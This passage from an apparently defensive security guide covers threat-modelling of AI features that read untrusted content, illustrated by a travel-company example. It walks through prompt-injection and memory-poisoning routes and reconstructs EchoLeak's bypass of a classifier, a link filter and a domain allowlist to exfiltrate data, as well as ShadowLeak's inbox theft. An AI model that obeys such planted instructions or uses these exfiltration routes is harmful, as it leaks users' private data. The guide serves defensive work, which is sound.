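*Divide and Doubt* tests an attacker whose position is close to a hotel guest's. In its black-box setting, the attacker receives no rankings or scores from the search program. The testers put all the planted passages into the store, freeze it and run several models against it, without rewriting anything after seeing the answers. They also count how many planted passages reach the top results before any defence acts.

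A team can easily repeat that last measurement by planting harmless marked passages in a test store, asking common questions and counting how many of the passages the system retrieves. If it retrieves most of them, its safety depends on the model ignoring planted text. A rate measured on another system is a poor substitute, because retrieval design may change the result. *Architecture Matters* (2026) compares different designs under this kind of poisoning.

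### Email and other connectors

Email lets an attacker choose the victim, and the message arrives without anyone's approval.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a user's work email and files. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, found that one email from outside could make it send out private data without the user clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025) reconstructs the attack, which had to get past several defences in turn:

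| Stage | Defence in the way | Why the defence failed |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot reads the attacker's email along with the user's own material | A classifier that looks for prompt injection | It didn't recognise the instructions |
| The model puts private data into a web address in its answer | A filter that removes outside links | The attacker used a less common way of writing a link |
| The user's screen loads an image from that address automatically | A list of domains that the page may contact | A Microsoft Teams address on the list would fetch other addresses |

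In the last failure, approving a domain in effect approved everything that the domain could be made to contact. Blocking all but approved domains is a sensible precaution, and Microsoft had good reason to approve its own. But the Teams service would fetch an address on Copilot's behalf, so the private data left through a Microsoft service.

Each of the three defences was useful, since an attacker who could beat only two would have obtained nothing. A team that examined them one at a time might have judged each adequate. It would have had to follow the email from the mailbox to the outgoing request to find the whole attack.

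Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high). Both records list the attack as needing no privileges and no action by the user, so the difference shows that severity scores involve judgement.

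A related attack, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Instructions hidden in an email told the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox, put it in a web address and visit that address. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the agent's servers, so it might never appear in the user's browser or the employer's security logs. When an agent runs on a supplier's computers, the team should find out who could see such a request.

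### Web pages, files and tool results

The author of a web page usually can't choose which assistants will read it or what their users will have asked, but one page can reach many strangers. An attacker who uses a file depends on somebody else to upload it, as the job applicant in David C's example depends on the recruiter. The uploader may trust the file because it looks like an ordinary CV or invoice.

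Tool results need close attention because they can contain text written by third parties. If the booking assistant asks an events service what is on near a hotel, the service may return a description written by a concert's promoter. The assistant may then make a booking with that text in its context.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack AI agents. Gray Swan, an AI security company, organised it with the British and American government AI institutes and several AI developers. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). They broke every model at least once.

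Participants had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. Dziemian and colleagues required this concealment because users tend to read only the final reply. A customer who sees "Your room is booked" won't know that the assistant has also sent their travel history to a stranger. A threat model that relies on users to notice an attack should therefore state what they would see.

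### Saved memory

Memory makes an attack last longer because the assistant copies the attacker's text out of the conversation and keeps it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes this as two operations. When session *t* ends, the system updates its memory M using τ, the record of everything the agent read and did in that session: Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ). U is the product's method for selecting and storing entries. Before a session begins, the system retrieves entries that seem relevant to the new task x and adds them to the context as c: cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ), where ρ is the retrieval step.

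Suppose the booking assistant reads a travel blog on Monday that says the reader always prefers a certain hotel chain. The blog becomes part of Monday's record, and the system may save the preference as a fact about the customer. In June the customer asks for a hotel in Lisbon, the system retrieves the preference, and the assistant recommends the chain. The blog may no longer exist by then, and unless the saved entry records its origin, the assistant can't distinguish the preference from something the customer said. The recommendation then enters June's record, which can strengthen the false preference.

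In *MemoryDojo*'s tests, the attacker can alter a tool result but not the system prompt, the user's requests, the memory software or any later tool result. The attacker therefore needs no access to the memory itself.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested attacks in which outside content leads an assistant to save an invented fact about its user and act on it in a later conversation. The same wording could produce false memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Adding warnings to the prompt helped inconsistently, depending on the model and on whether the attacker adapted to the warning.

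*Hidden in Memory* also tested whether the attack leaves traces inside a model, using probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) trained to separate poisoned inputs from normal ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99. Probes transferred to another model by a simple method scored between 0.48 and 0.54, though a more careful method reached 0.74 to 0.85. Most teams rent a model and can't see its internal activity, so for now this defence is mainly available to model developers.

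*MemPoison* (2026) found that inspecting each entry before saving it works much less well once the attacker stops writing plainly false entries. The harder cases include corruption that builds up from several pieces and entries that stay dormant until a particular situation arises. For example, "the customer wants confirmations copied to the family address" looks harmless until a message supplies an address.

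*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving entries aggressively improves an agent's performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. It also found that existing defences against prompt injection cover memory poisoning only partly. The travel company could reduce this risk and keep most of the benefit by saving only preferences that a customer has typed, since customers rarely need an assistant to remember claims about them from a blog.

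### How often injections succeed

Developers and independent testers now publish success rates for indirect prompt injection. The rates vary widely, partly because the tests allow different numbers of attempts.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
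| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | | 20.0% after 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan tracker | | 2.3% after 15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, Gray Swan tracker | | 94.3% after 15 |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the next three rows. The last two rows are the newest, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports them from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the safety tests Gray Swan runs on each new model.

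Claude models came close behind Gemini in the tracker, although Opus 5 had scored slightly better than 2.3% in July. The two results may not be comparable, because Gray Swan's December changelog refers to version 2.0 of its injection benchmark, which may contain different attacks.

If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For Opus 4.5, with *p* at 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The most likely explanation is that some test situations are much harder to attack than others, so extra attempts keep failing in those after the easier ones have been breached.

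A team can't change *p* very much, but it can often limit *k*. The travel company allows one review per stay, so a guest gets very few attempts, whereas Marta can edit her listing every day. Email is worse because messages cost almost nothing to send. If the 0.2% rate for Opus 5 held for real messages, an attacker who sent 1,000 could expect about two to succeed.

Attack success rates depend on the setting and the attacker's methods as well as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but with a graphical interface it failed on nearly a fifth of first attempts. In the graphical setting, extra safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. VentureBeat reports that an attacker who adapted to Opus 4.8 succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in coding tasks, and on 2.09% with safeguards. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.6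 had in a similar setting, perhaps because the attacks had improved.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 also covers browser agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. This is a large improvement, and a team can reasonably pick a model partly for its resistance to injection. The gap between 2.3% and 94.3% among current models may matter more than anything the team writes in its own prompts.

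OpenAI's own tests show why a team should check whether a failure rate covers direct or indirect prompt injection. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but on 3.77% of indirect ones, a rate about 75 times as high. For a support team's feature that reads customers' emails, the indirect rate is the relevant one. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that these percentages describe attempts in test environments and don't give the probability of a real breach.

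A score near zero may also mean that the test has become too easy. OpenAI trained an automated attacker partly because its latest models had saturated the commonly used tests (*GPT-Red*, 2026). In one recent case, a commissioned test of an AI coding agent found a 0.00% attack success rate, but a researcher with a targeted attack then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small sample (Heaton, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, 2026). Benchmarks apply prepared attacks to many products and can miss attacks that a determined adversary develops by studying one.

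### Attacks outside the laboratory

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers, who may attempt things that criminals don't bother with. Google looked for real attempts by searching Common Crawl, an archive that collects between two and three billion web pages each month, for phrases typical of prompt injection. This search turned up mainly articles and research papers about prompt injection. Google's researchers then used the Gemini model to judge whether each phrase was out of place, and checked the results by hand.

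Many of the real examples were pranks, such as hidden instructions for an assistant to change its tone. Other site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, or wanted AI agents to stay away. One tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Businesses also hid instructions for assistants to recommend them over their competitors, and an automated marketing tool appeared to have written one of the more elaborate examples.

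Google found only a few crude attempts to steal data and no significant use of the data-theft techniques that researchers published in 2025. Some pages contained commands to delete a user's files, but Google considered them unlikely to work. Detections in the malicious category rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, possibly from a small base.

The search could easily have missed skilled attackers, who have no reason to use familiar phrases. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and can't include private email, the route EchoLeak used. So Google's results are better evidence of what ordinary website owners try than of what a spy or professional thief would do.

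Other companies have seen attacks in data from their own security products. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. According to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, it documented 22 techniques for building such attacks and what it describes as the first observed case of an advertiser using hidden instructions to get past an AI reviewer. The security company Forcepoint also found live examples while searching public websites, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Both companies sell protection against attacks, so they have an interest in finding them, but Google's independent search makes it hard to doubt that people are attempting them.

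Marta is the most realistic adversary on the travel company's list, because these reports show that businesses like hers already hide text to win recommendations. An attack by the thief is less certain but would do much more damage, and the experiments with retrieval stores and email show that the techniques exist. The company should probably expect many attempts like Marta's soon after launch and design the feature so that a single attempt like the thief's can't reach a customer's card details.

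The table gathers the routes together, with a question for the team to answer about each one before it builds the feature.

| Route | Who can write | How long it lasts | Best evidence | Question for the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and feedback data | Web authors, data suppliers, users who submit examples or ratings | The life of the model | Souly and colleagues: 250 documents produced a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters | Could one person supply a few hundred examples, and could we retrain without them? |
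| Retrieval store | Anyone who can add or edit a document | Until someone removes the document | PoisonedRAG, as *TRIS* describes it: five documents per question, over 90% success | Which common questions would bring up a stranger's text? |
| Live web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | Usually one answer | Google: real attempts, mostly crude, with malicious ones rising | What can the assistant do after it has read a page? |
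| Email and tickets | Anyone who knows the address | One answer, or more if the assistant rereads the message | *EchoLeak*: one email could extract private data from a product in wide use | By what routes can data leave, including through services we trust? |
| File uploads | The file's author, often a stranger to the person who uploads it | One conversation | TechRepublic: 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol across OpenAI's indirect tests, which don't isolate files | Does the system trust a file because it trusts the person who uploaded it? |
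| Tool results | The service's operator and anyone who supplies its records | Every later step of the task | Dziemian and colleagues: attackers broke all 13 models | Which actions can follow a tool result without anyone's approval? |
| Saved memory | The user, and authors of material that the assistant reads | Until someone deletes the entry | *Hidden in Memory*: outside content created false memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Can text from a stranger become a saved fact about the user? |

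## Finding trust boundaries and recording them in a table

The travel company knows who can write to its listings and what they might achieve by it, but it still has to find where a check could stop them. Trail of Bits' method for this, TRAIL (Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle), covers every connection between components in turn, so a team is less likely to skip one because it looks harmless.

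TRAIL began as an extension of Mozilla's Rapid Risk Assessment, which examines a single component. Trail of Bits widened it to whole systems, because two components that work properly alone can still create a weakness when they interact. TRAIL also took ideas from NIST's draft SP 800-154, *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), which starts from selected data within a system and models both how someone might attack that data and how its owner defends it. NIST announced in January 2025 that it planned to finalise the document, nine years after publishing it for comment.

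### From components to threat actor paths

The travel company could apply the method in five steps:

1. List the components. The company writes down the customer's app, the assistant, the booking service, the trip-history database, the listings database and the public website, where hotels edit listings and guests post reviews. Old components belong on the list if the new feature will touch them.
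2. Mark every connection where a security check applies, or where the requirements call for one. Hotels and guests log in to the website, and customers log in to the app. The booking service accepts commands only on behalf of a customer or employee who has logged in.
3. Group components that sit behind the same checks into trust zones. The assistant, the booking service and both databases run on one internal network under the same administrator accounts. Someone who broke into one could reach the others, so they form a single zone. The website faces the internet and forms another.
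4. List the connections between zones. A hotel's computer connects to the website, the website writes to the listings database, and the customer's app connects to the assistant.
5. Pair each connection with the adversaries who can use it. Marta reaches the website with her own account and the thief reaches it with a stolen one. The guest with a grudge can use only the review form.

Trail of Bits calls each pair in the last step a threat actor path. The idea comes from the NIST draft's definition of an attack vector, which includes the component an attack comes from and the data an attacker uses to reach a weakness in another component. The data matters most for an ingestion feature, since Marta's whole attack consists of words in a listing.

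The team then writes threat scenarios, each describing how an adversary could exploit one connection that crosses a boundary. In 2022, Trail of Bits assessed Linkerd, software that manages traffic between the parts of an application. In one scenario, an insider with access only to the zone for users' applications could query a metrics service in another zone and learn about components that should have been hidden from them. The record of this scenario has four columns: originating zone, destination zone, actor and description.

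Throughout the work, Trail of Bits interviews the system's builders and reads their documentation to uncover unwritten assumptions. At the travel company, one such assumption would probably be that the listings database is safe because the company owns it.

### Where AI systems break the usual drawing

A team could complete all five steps without questioning that assumption. The assistant and the listings database are in the same zone, so the new arrow between them doesn't cross a boundary. Marta typed text into a form, the website accepted it and the database stored it, all as the designers intended, so she hasn't broken into anything either.

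A language model may treat a stored description as an instruction, so the team can't stop here as it reasonably could with most software. It also needs a boundary where text enters the model's context, even if the text comes from a database in the same zone. The second step allows for this boundary, but the team has to know that a check is needed there.

Microsoft calls the pipeline that assembles the prompt a "first-class security boundary". The travel company can draw the code that builds the prompt as a separate component, with separate incoming arrows for the developer's instructions, the customer's question, the trip history, the listings and any saved memories. A diagram that shows only "assistant" with one arrow from "internal data" hides which of these sources cross a trust boundary.

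Microsoft also warns that trust assumptions build up as a system retrieves, transforms, stores and reuses context. Suppose a program condenses forty guest reviews into a paragraph. The code that builds the prompt receives text labelled "review summary" from one of the company's own services, and its programmer may never learn that the summary is based on what guests wrote. Microsoft reports that many teams find their AI systems more likely to fail in such gaps than at the obvious boundaries.

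Other boundaries are easy to miss because they don't separate two machines. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, includes the boundaries between saved memory and a new session, and between an add-on registry and a developer who installs an add-on from it. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) adds a boundary inside the agent, between planning and execution. A plan to cancel a customer's hotel booking does no harm until some code carries it out, so that code is a natural place for a check.

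### The least trusted input sets the level

NCC Group, a security consultancy that has attacked dozens of AI applications for its clients, argues that there is no secure way to expose a model to untrusted data and still trust its output. If that is right, the trust boundary around a model's input also determines what every component after the model can safely accept.

NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* explains that anyone who supplies a substantial part of a model's input can manipulate its output and may control it completely. Designers should therefore treat the model as that person's agent. When several people supply text, designers can't tell in advance whose text the model will follow, so they should trust the model only as much as the least trusted of those people. For example, if a prompt combines a developer's fixed instructions, a customer's question and public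 product reviews, the output is only as trustworthy as something a reviewer wrote.

The low trust also passes downstream. A malicious review can make the first model put an injection in its summary, so a second model that reads the summary gets the same trust level as the first, even though it never reads the reviews themselves.

One way to test a design against this argument is to treat the model itself as a potential threat actor, as David Brauchler of NCC Group proposes in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (2024). Magpie's maintainers later did much the same with their steered agent.

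Computer scientists worked out a similar rule in the 1970s for protecting military data from sabotage. In the low-water-mark version of the Biba model, every program and every file has an integrity level, which is higher the more it can be relied on. When a program *s* reads a file *o*, the program's level becomes:

I′(s) = min(I(s), I(o))

The program may then change only files at or below its new level. Reading can lower the level but never raise it, so the level reflects the least trusted data the program has read. Researchers now apply the same rule to agents. *APPA* (2026) takes the minimum of the trust labels when two streams of information combine, and in *SPA* (2026) a value derived from several sources is no more trusted than the least trusted of them.

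A team can apply the rule to a whole diagram. Let b(v) be the level a component *v* would have if it read nothing, and let u₁ to uₙ be the components that send it data. Then:

I(v) = min(b(v), I(u₁), …, I(uₙ))

Four of the travel company's components are the customer's request, the listings database, the assistant and the booking service. Level 2 means the company's own code and staff, level 1 a logged-in customer, and level 0 anybody else. The request goes to the assistant, which sends commands to the booking service. At first the listings database feeds only the website, so it has no arrow to the assistant until the new feature adds one.

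| Component | Level if it read nothing | Level before the feature | Level after the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Listings database | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant | 2 | min(2, 1) = 1 | min(2, 1, 0) = 0 |
| Booking service | 2 | min(2, 1) = 1 | min(2, 0) = 0 |

Suppose the booking service offers five privileged actions, meaning actions that a person at level 0 should never be able to trigger. Four require the person to be a customer: showing past trips, making a booking, changing one and cancelling one. The fifth, a refund outside the normal rules, requires an employee.

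Before the feature, text in a listing had no path to the booking service, so Marta and the thief could reach none of the five privileged actions. The feature added one arrow between two old components, and now they and every hotel that can edit a listing can reach four. The booking service checks that a customer has logged in, but the assistant works inside the customer's session, so it passes that check no matter who wrote the instructions it is following. The refund stays out of reach because it requires an employee's login, which the assistant doesn't have.

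The booking service also falls to level 0, so any record it creates on the assistant's instructions is now only as reliable as a listing. If the assistant reads those records as trip history next month, disconnecting the listings won't bring it back to level 1, because text from a listing may already have shaped the history.

Under the original military rule, the system would refuse all four actions once the assistant had read a listing. One variant of the Biba model allows every action and only records how far corruption could have spread. A threat model uses the rule in this second way. The numbers show where a check is missing, and people decide what to do about it.

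### How far to take the rule

Enforcing the rule strictly would make the travel company's feature useless, because customers want the assistant to read about a hotel and then book it. Biba's low-water-mark policy had the same problem. A program that read one bad file could lose the ability to change files it needed until it was restarted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a similar problem for agents, which may have good reason to follow outside documentation. It suggests that a signature from an authenticated maintainer could justify a less restrictive label.

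NCC Group's claim about untrusted output is best read as a claim about free text, because NCC Group allows an exception for other kinds of output. A model that has read untrusted text may pass a value to a trusted component if the value is of a safe type, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list, and ordinary code checks it. In NCC Group's example, a malicious product description can cause the model to suggest the wrong quantity, but an integer can't carry an instruction. The travel company could pass a hotel's identification number in the same way. This would protect the trusted model from Marta's instructions, but the customer might still be recommended her hotel when it doesn't deserve it.

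Recent models resist almost all injections, yet an assistant that follows one malicious listing in 500 gets the same level 0 as one that follows every listing. This is right for a threat model, because the level describes what an adversary could cause, however rarely. But the level doesn't help a team choose between two models or decide which gap to close first. Those decisions also require measured success rates, which NCC Group doesn't provide. NCC Group sells tests of AI applications, although its argument depends more on the design of language models than on that experience.

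The rule is harder to apply to training. A developer who trained a model on public web pages let strangers influence it long before the travel company bought access. Taken literally, the rule would put that model at level 0 before it read any listings, and every diagram would lead to the same result. The company therefore has to assume that the supplier's model is sound, set b(v) accordingly and record the assumption. Magpie's maintainers did something similar when they excluded a malicious model supplier.

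A single scale can also be too crude. A hotel is an excellent source on its own breakfast hours and a poor one on a rival's cleanliness, while the reverse may be true of a guest. *SPA* permits levels that can't be ranked against each other. When a result draws on two sources with such levels, its level is no higher than either. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) treats integrity as a matter of which sources influenced the data, so after an agent reads a web page, the label can name the site. A team working on paper can do the same by writing "Marta's hotel" instead of a zero.

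The formula also leaves out secrecy, which SPA tracks with a separate confidentiality label on each value. Unlike integrity, confidentiality can rise when sources are combined: a value derived from several sources is at least as secret as the most secret of them. Once the assistant has read both a listing and a customer's trip history, its context is as unreliable as the listing and as private as the history. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) places this combination of untrusted and confidential at the top of its scale, where it permits the fewest onward flows. The paper orders integrity in the opposite direction from Biba, with untrusted data above trusted data, which matters when comparing their formulas.

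### What to put in the table

A trust-boundary table has one row for each data flow that crosses a boundary. The Linkerd columns are a good start, but an ingestion feature needs more. The travel company's table might begin like this:

| Flow | Who controls the data | Trusted for | What the receiver can do with it | Check today | How we know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's app to prompt | The logged-in customer | Requests about that customer's own trips | Send four kinds of command to the booking service | Login | Tested |
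| Listings database to prompt | Hotel staff, agencies, thieves with stolen accounts | Nothing | The same four | None | Read from the design |
| Guest reviews to prompt | Guests, and rivals who pay them | Nothing | The same four | One review per stay | Website's documentation |
| Assistant to booking service | The least trusted author in the prompt | Nothing, once the prompt contains a listing | Charge a card, change or cancel a stay, return past trips | The customer's session | Tested |
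| Assistant to customer's screen | The least trusted author in the prompt | Nothing, once the prompt contains a listing | Display a link or load an image | Unknown | Nobody has looked |

The flow needs both a start and an end, because a listing that is harmless when sent to a web page is dangerous when sent to the prompt. The second column should name people from the team's list of writers.

The "trusted for" column works better with a phrase than with a yes or no. For example, a customer's request deserves trust about that customer's trips but not about anyone else's. The next column records consequences, so a reader can see which untrusted rows lead to serious harm. If the team finds the consequences column hard to fill in, it probably doesn't know what permissions the receiver has.

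For the check, the team writes what exists today. "None" is a useful entry, and much better than a check planned for before launch. The check should also be relevant to the adversary in the same row. A limit of one review per stay slows a guest down but doesn't inspect the review's text. The customer's session in the fourth row keeps out people who aren't customers, but it doesn't protect against a listing.

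The last column keeps readers from mistaking guesses for facts. Apache Magpie tags each claim in its threat model as documented, confirmed by a maintainer, assumed or inferred from the code. Its maintainers can't dismiss a security report based on an assumption or an inference. A small team could use just the labels "tested", "documented" and "guess".

The last two rows describe data leaving the assistant. Teams that think of ingestion only as input tend to omit these rows, but the *EchoLeak* attack needed an outgoing image request to send out the stolen data.

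Brauchler, in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, recommends a different layout, which he calls a source/sink matrix. Sources of data run across the top, and the components that consume the model's output run down the side. Each cell gives the harm that could result if an adversary controlled that source. For the travel company, the cell in the listings column and the customer's screen row might read "link to a fake payment page". The matrix leaves out the model and shows both ends of an attack together, which a row-by-row table can't do. It has no space for checks or evidence, so it is better used alongside the table than in place of it.

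### The tables in Magpie's threat model

Apache Magpie splits the information across several tables. One lists eight roles and how far the project trusts each. The project trusts the maintainer who runs the software, and it trusts its shared settings because they change only through a reviewed proposal. It does not trust people who write outside content. It calls the model a "semi-trusted executor" because the model follows instructions but can make mistakes or be influenced by what it reads. The project trusts model suppliers only with the class of data it has approved them to receive.

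Another table lists twelve classes of input, with columns for who controls each, how far the project trusts it, which component reads it and where the claim comes from. Eight of the twelve are untrusted. They include some that a less careful team would have trusted:

- Comments in the private tracker, because the author of a confidential comment may still be hostile.
- Commands and files that Magpie's own agent produces, because a stranger's email may have shaped them.
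- The output of other companies' models, even when Magpie asked for it as a second opinion.

Three more classes are trusted, one of them only after a program has verified it. The twelfth class, responses from services such as GitHub, has a split entry. An encrypted connection proves that a response came from GitHub, so Magpie trusts its origin, but it treats the content as untrusted because GitHub can deliver unaltered a comment that a criminal wrote. The travel company should make the same distinction for its events service, because a secure connection identifies the service but gives no information about the promoter who wrote the description.

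Magpie's threat model doesn't always keep to this distinction. An older part, now an appendix, assumes that mailing-list archives and the services that register security flaws are authoritative for the data they return, but also lists archive pages among the sources that an attacker may control. Both can be true if "authoritative" means only that the archive reproduces each message accurately, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that the message can be believed. Two columns, one for the sender's identity and one for the content, would remove the ambiguity.

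Boundaries B1 to B5 come from the appendix, which covers Magpie's security work, and B6 to B9 apply to the whole framework.

| Boundary | What it separates | What could go wrong there |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | Outside text and the agent | The agent obeys instructions in a report |
| B2 | The agent and the private tracker | The agent reads or changes a record without authority |
| B3 | The private tracker and the public code | Confidential details appear in public |
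| B4 | The time before an announcement and the time after | Correct information comes out too early |
| B5 | The maintainer's computer and outside services | Secrets leave, or a tampered page arrives |
| B6 | The agent and the programs that check its commands | The agent writes something that misleads a checking program |
| B7 | The source of Magpie's code and the maintainer's computer | An installation or upgrade brings in hostile code |
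| B8 | Settings and the agent | A setting weakens a safety rule |
| B9 | Magpie and other companies' models | Private material reaches a model that shouldn't have it |

B4 would be very hard to find by drawing boxes and arrows. The description of a flaw may be secret on Monday and public on Friday while staying in the same database, so it never crosses a line on the diagram. A travel company has boundaries of this kind too, for example around a sale it hasn't announced.

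B8 has a weak check. Settings may add to Magpie's safety rules but must never loosen them, and no program enforces this. Instead, the model reads the settings and is supposed to ignore any that conflict with the rules. This weakness is stated openly in the threat model, and it is less serious than it would be at B1 because people the project trusts write the settings. The "check" column should still record whether code or a model does the checking because, by NCC Group's argument, a model that has already read a hostile email can't be trusted to judge a setting.

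Another admission is that the programs that fetch mail and comments for Magpie's agent pass the text on without marking it as untrusted. The trust levels are therefore recorded in the document but not attached to the data, so every later component has to work out where its input came from.

### What a table shows and what it hides

A missing check is easier to notice as an empty cell in a table than on an arrow in a diagram. A team can also sort the rows by trust, or compare the table with a list of components to see whether anything is missing. Apache Magpie includes a check of this kind, which confirms that every program connecting it to an outside service reads at least one of the twelve classes of input. Confirming this from a diagram with fifty arrows would take much longer.

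Attacks that pass through several rows of the table are much harder to see. Magpie's threat model describes one that takes a week. On the first day, a hostile reporter emails a report containing hidden instructions, and the agent copies it into the private tracker without recognising them. On the seventh day, a maintainer asks the agent to update the tracker. The agent reads the copied report, which looks like its own earlier writing, and follows the instructions. This attack can succeed even if the email and tracker rows each have a sensible check. *Clawed and Dangerous* notes more generally that trust boundaries aren't independent, and that one attack may cross several in sequence.

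Magpie treats the tracker as untrusted every time the agent reads it, as the lowest-input rule would recommend. To find such chains in its own table, a team can start from an untrusted row and identify what the receiver writes. It then finds the rows that begin with that output, gives them the same low trust level, and continues until it reaches a privileged action or finds no new rows. The travel company would go from the listings to the prompt, from the assistant to the booking service, and then from the trip history back to the prompt. That last flow isn't in its table yet, and the search would show that it should be. A diagram is better than a table for this search, which is a good reason to keep both.

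The table is also misleading about the prompt, because it gives the customer's question, the listing and the reviews separate rows and trust levels, while the model processes them as one stream of tokens. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the choice of which parts of a context to label and track separately as an open challenge. One label for the whole context is safe but makes everything untrusted after the first listing. Separate labels are more useful, but someone must then determine which parts influenced a given answer. The paper suggests research into labels that measure how much information an output carries about each input. Until such labels are reliable, the travel company should give every row that leaves the prompt the lowest trust level of any row that enters it, even if its developers have carefully marked where each piece of text begins and ends.

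## Writing invariants and enforcing them

In the travel company's trust-boundary table, the check on hotel listings is "None", although the assistant that reads them can charge a customer's card. Before adding a check, the team has to decide exactly what the check must guarantee. An invariant is a security property that must hold for every input, stated precisely enough that anyone can recognise a violation.

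### The parts of an invariant

A team's first invariant for a support assistant that reads customers' emails might be "the assistant ignores malicious email". Nobody could test this, because emails don't arrive marked as malicious, and people could disagree about whether an assistant that summarises a hostile message has ignored it. "The assistant never takes a recipient's address from message text" is much better, because a program can check it without judging the email, by comparing the address on every outgoing reply with the one on the customer's account.

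A complete entry for the second rule has five parts:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | The address on a reply comes from the customer's account, never from message text |
| Conditions | The reply goes through the company's mail service; letters that staff write by hand don't count |
| Symptom of a violation | A reply goes to an address that isn't on the account |
| Severity | High, because a reply can contain a customer's personal details |
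| Where enforced | In the mail service, which looks up the address itself and accepts none from the assistant |

The conditions keep the team from promising too much. The draft threat model for Apache Groovy, a programming language, has similar entries for ordinary software. One entry guarantees protection against SQL injection only if the programmer uses parameterised queries rather than pasting queries together by hand.

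The symptom gives testers something to look for. Magpie's maintainers choose it from six fixed terms, such as "info-leak" and "unapproved-action", so two people who find the same flaw will probably describe it the same way. Their four severity levels run from low, for extra hardening, to critical, for harm such as stolen passwords.

It is easy to leave out where an invariant is enforced, and Magpie's own table has no column for it. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a program guarantees the property or whether it depends on the model behaving as intended.

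To find its own invariants, the travel company can take each untrusted row of its table and ask what must never happen because of that data. Microsoft recommends asking early which actions a system should never take, since some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit. The company might replace its vague rules like this:

| Vague rule | Invariant |
|---|---|
| The assistant is careful with reviews and listings | No model that has read a review or listing can send a command to the booking service |
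| The assistant doesn't make unwanted bookings | The booking service charges a card only after the customer approves the hotel, dates and price on a screen that the service itself fills in |
| The assistant keeps trip histories private | The app never loads an image or displays a link whose address a model wrote |

Each invariant covers less than the vague rule beside it. None of them ensures that the assistant gives good advice, for example.

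### Why an instruction to the model isn't an invariant

A developer could write "never send mail to an address you find in a message" in the model's instructions, and the model would usually obey. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", questions how confident a developer can be that this will work every time, since an attack can be phrased in endless ways. He is equally suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he says 95% is a failing grade in web security.

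The arithmetic supports him. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, an attack with a success rate of *p* per attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of succeeding at least once in *n* independent attempts. At a 1% success rate, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Lower rates help, but an attacker can make up for them with more attempts:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
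|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the risk over 1,000 attempts below 1%, a developer would need a success rate of about one in 100,000.

Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. Real attempts often aren't independent. Suppose an attack always works against one in every hundred assistants and never works against the others. Against an assistant picked at random, 100 attempts have the same 1% chance of success as a single attempt, because an attack that fails once against an assistant will always fail against it.

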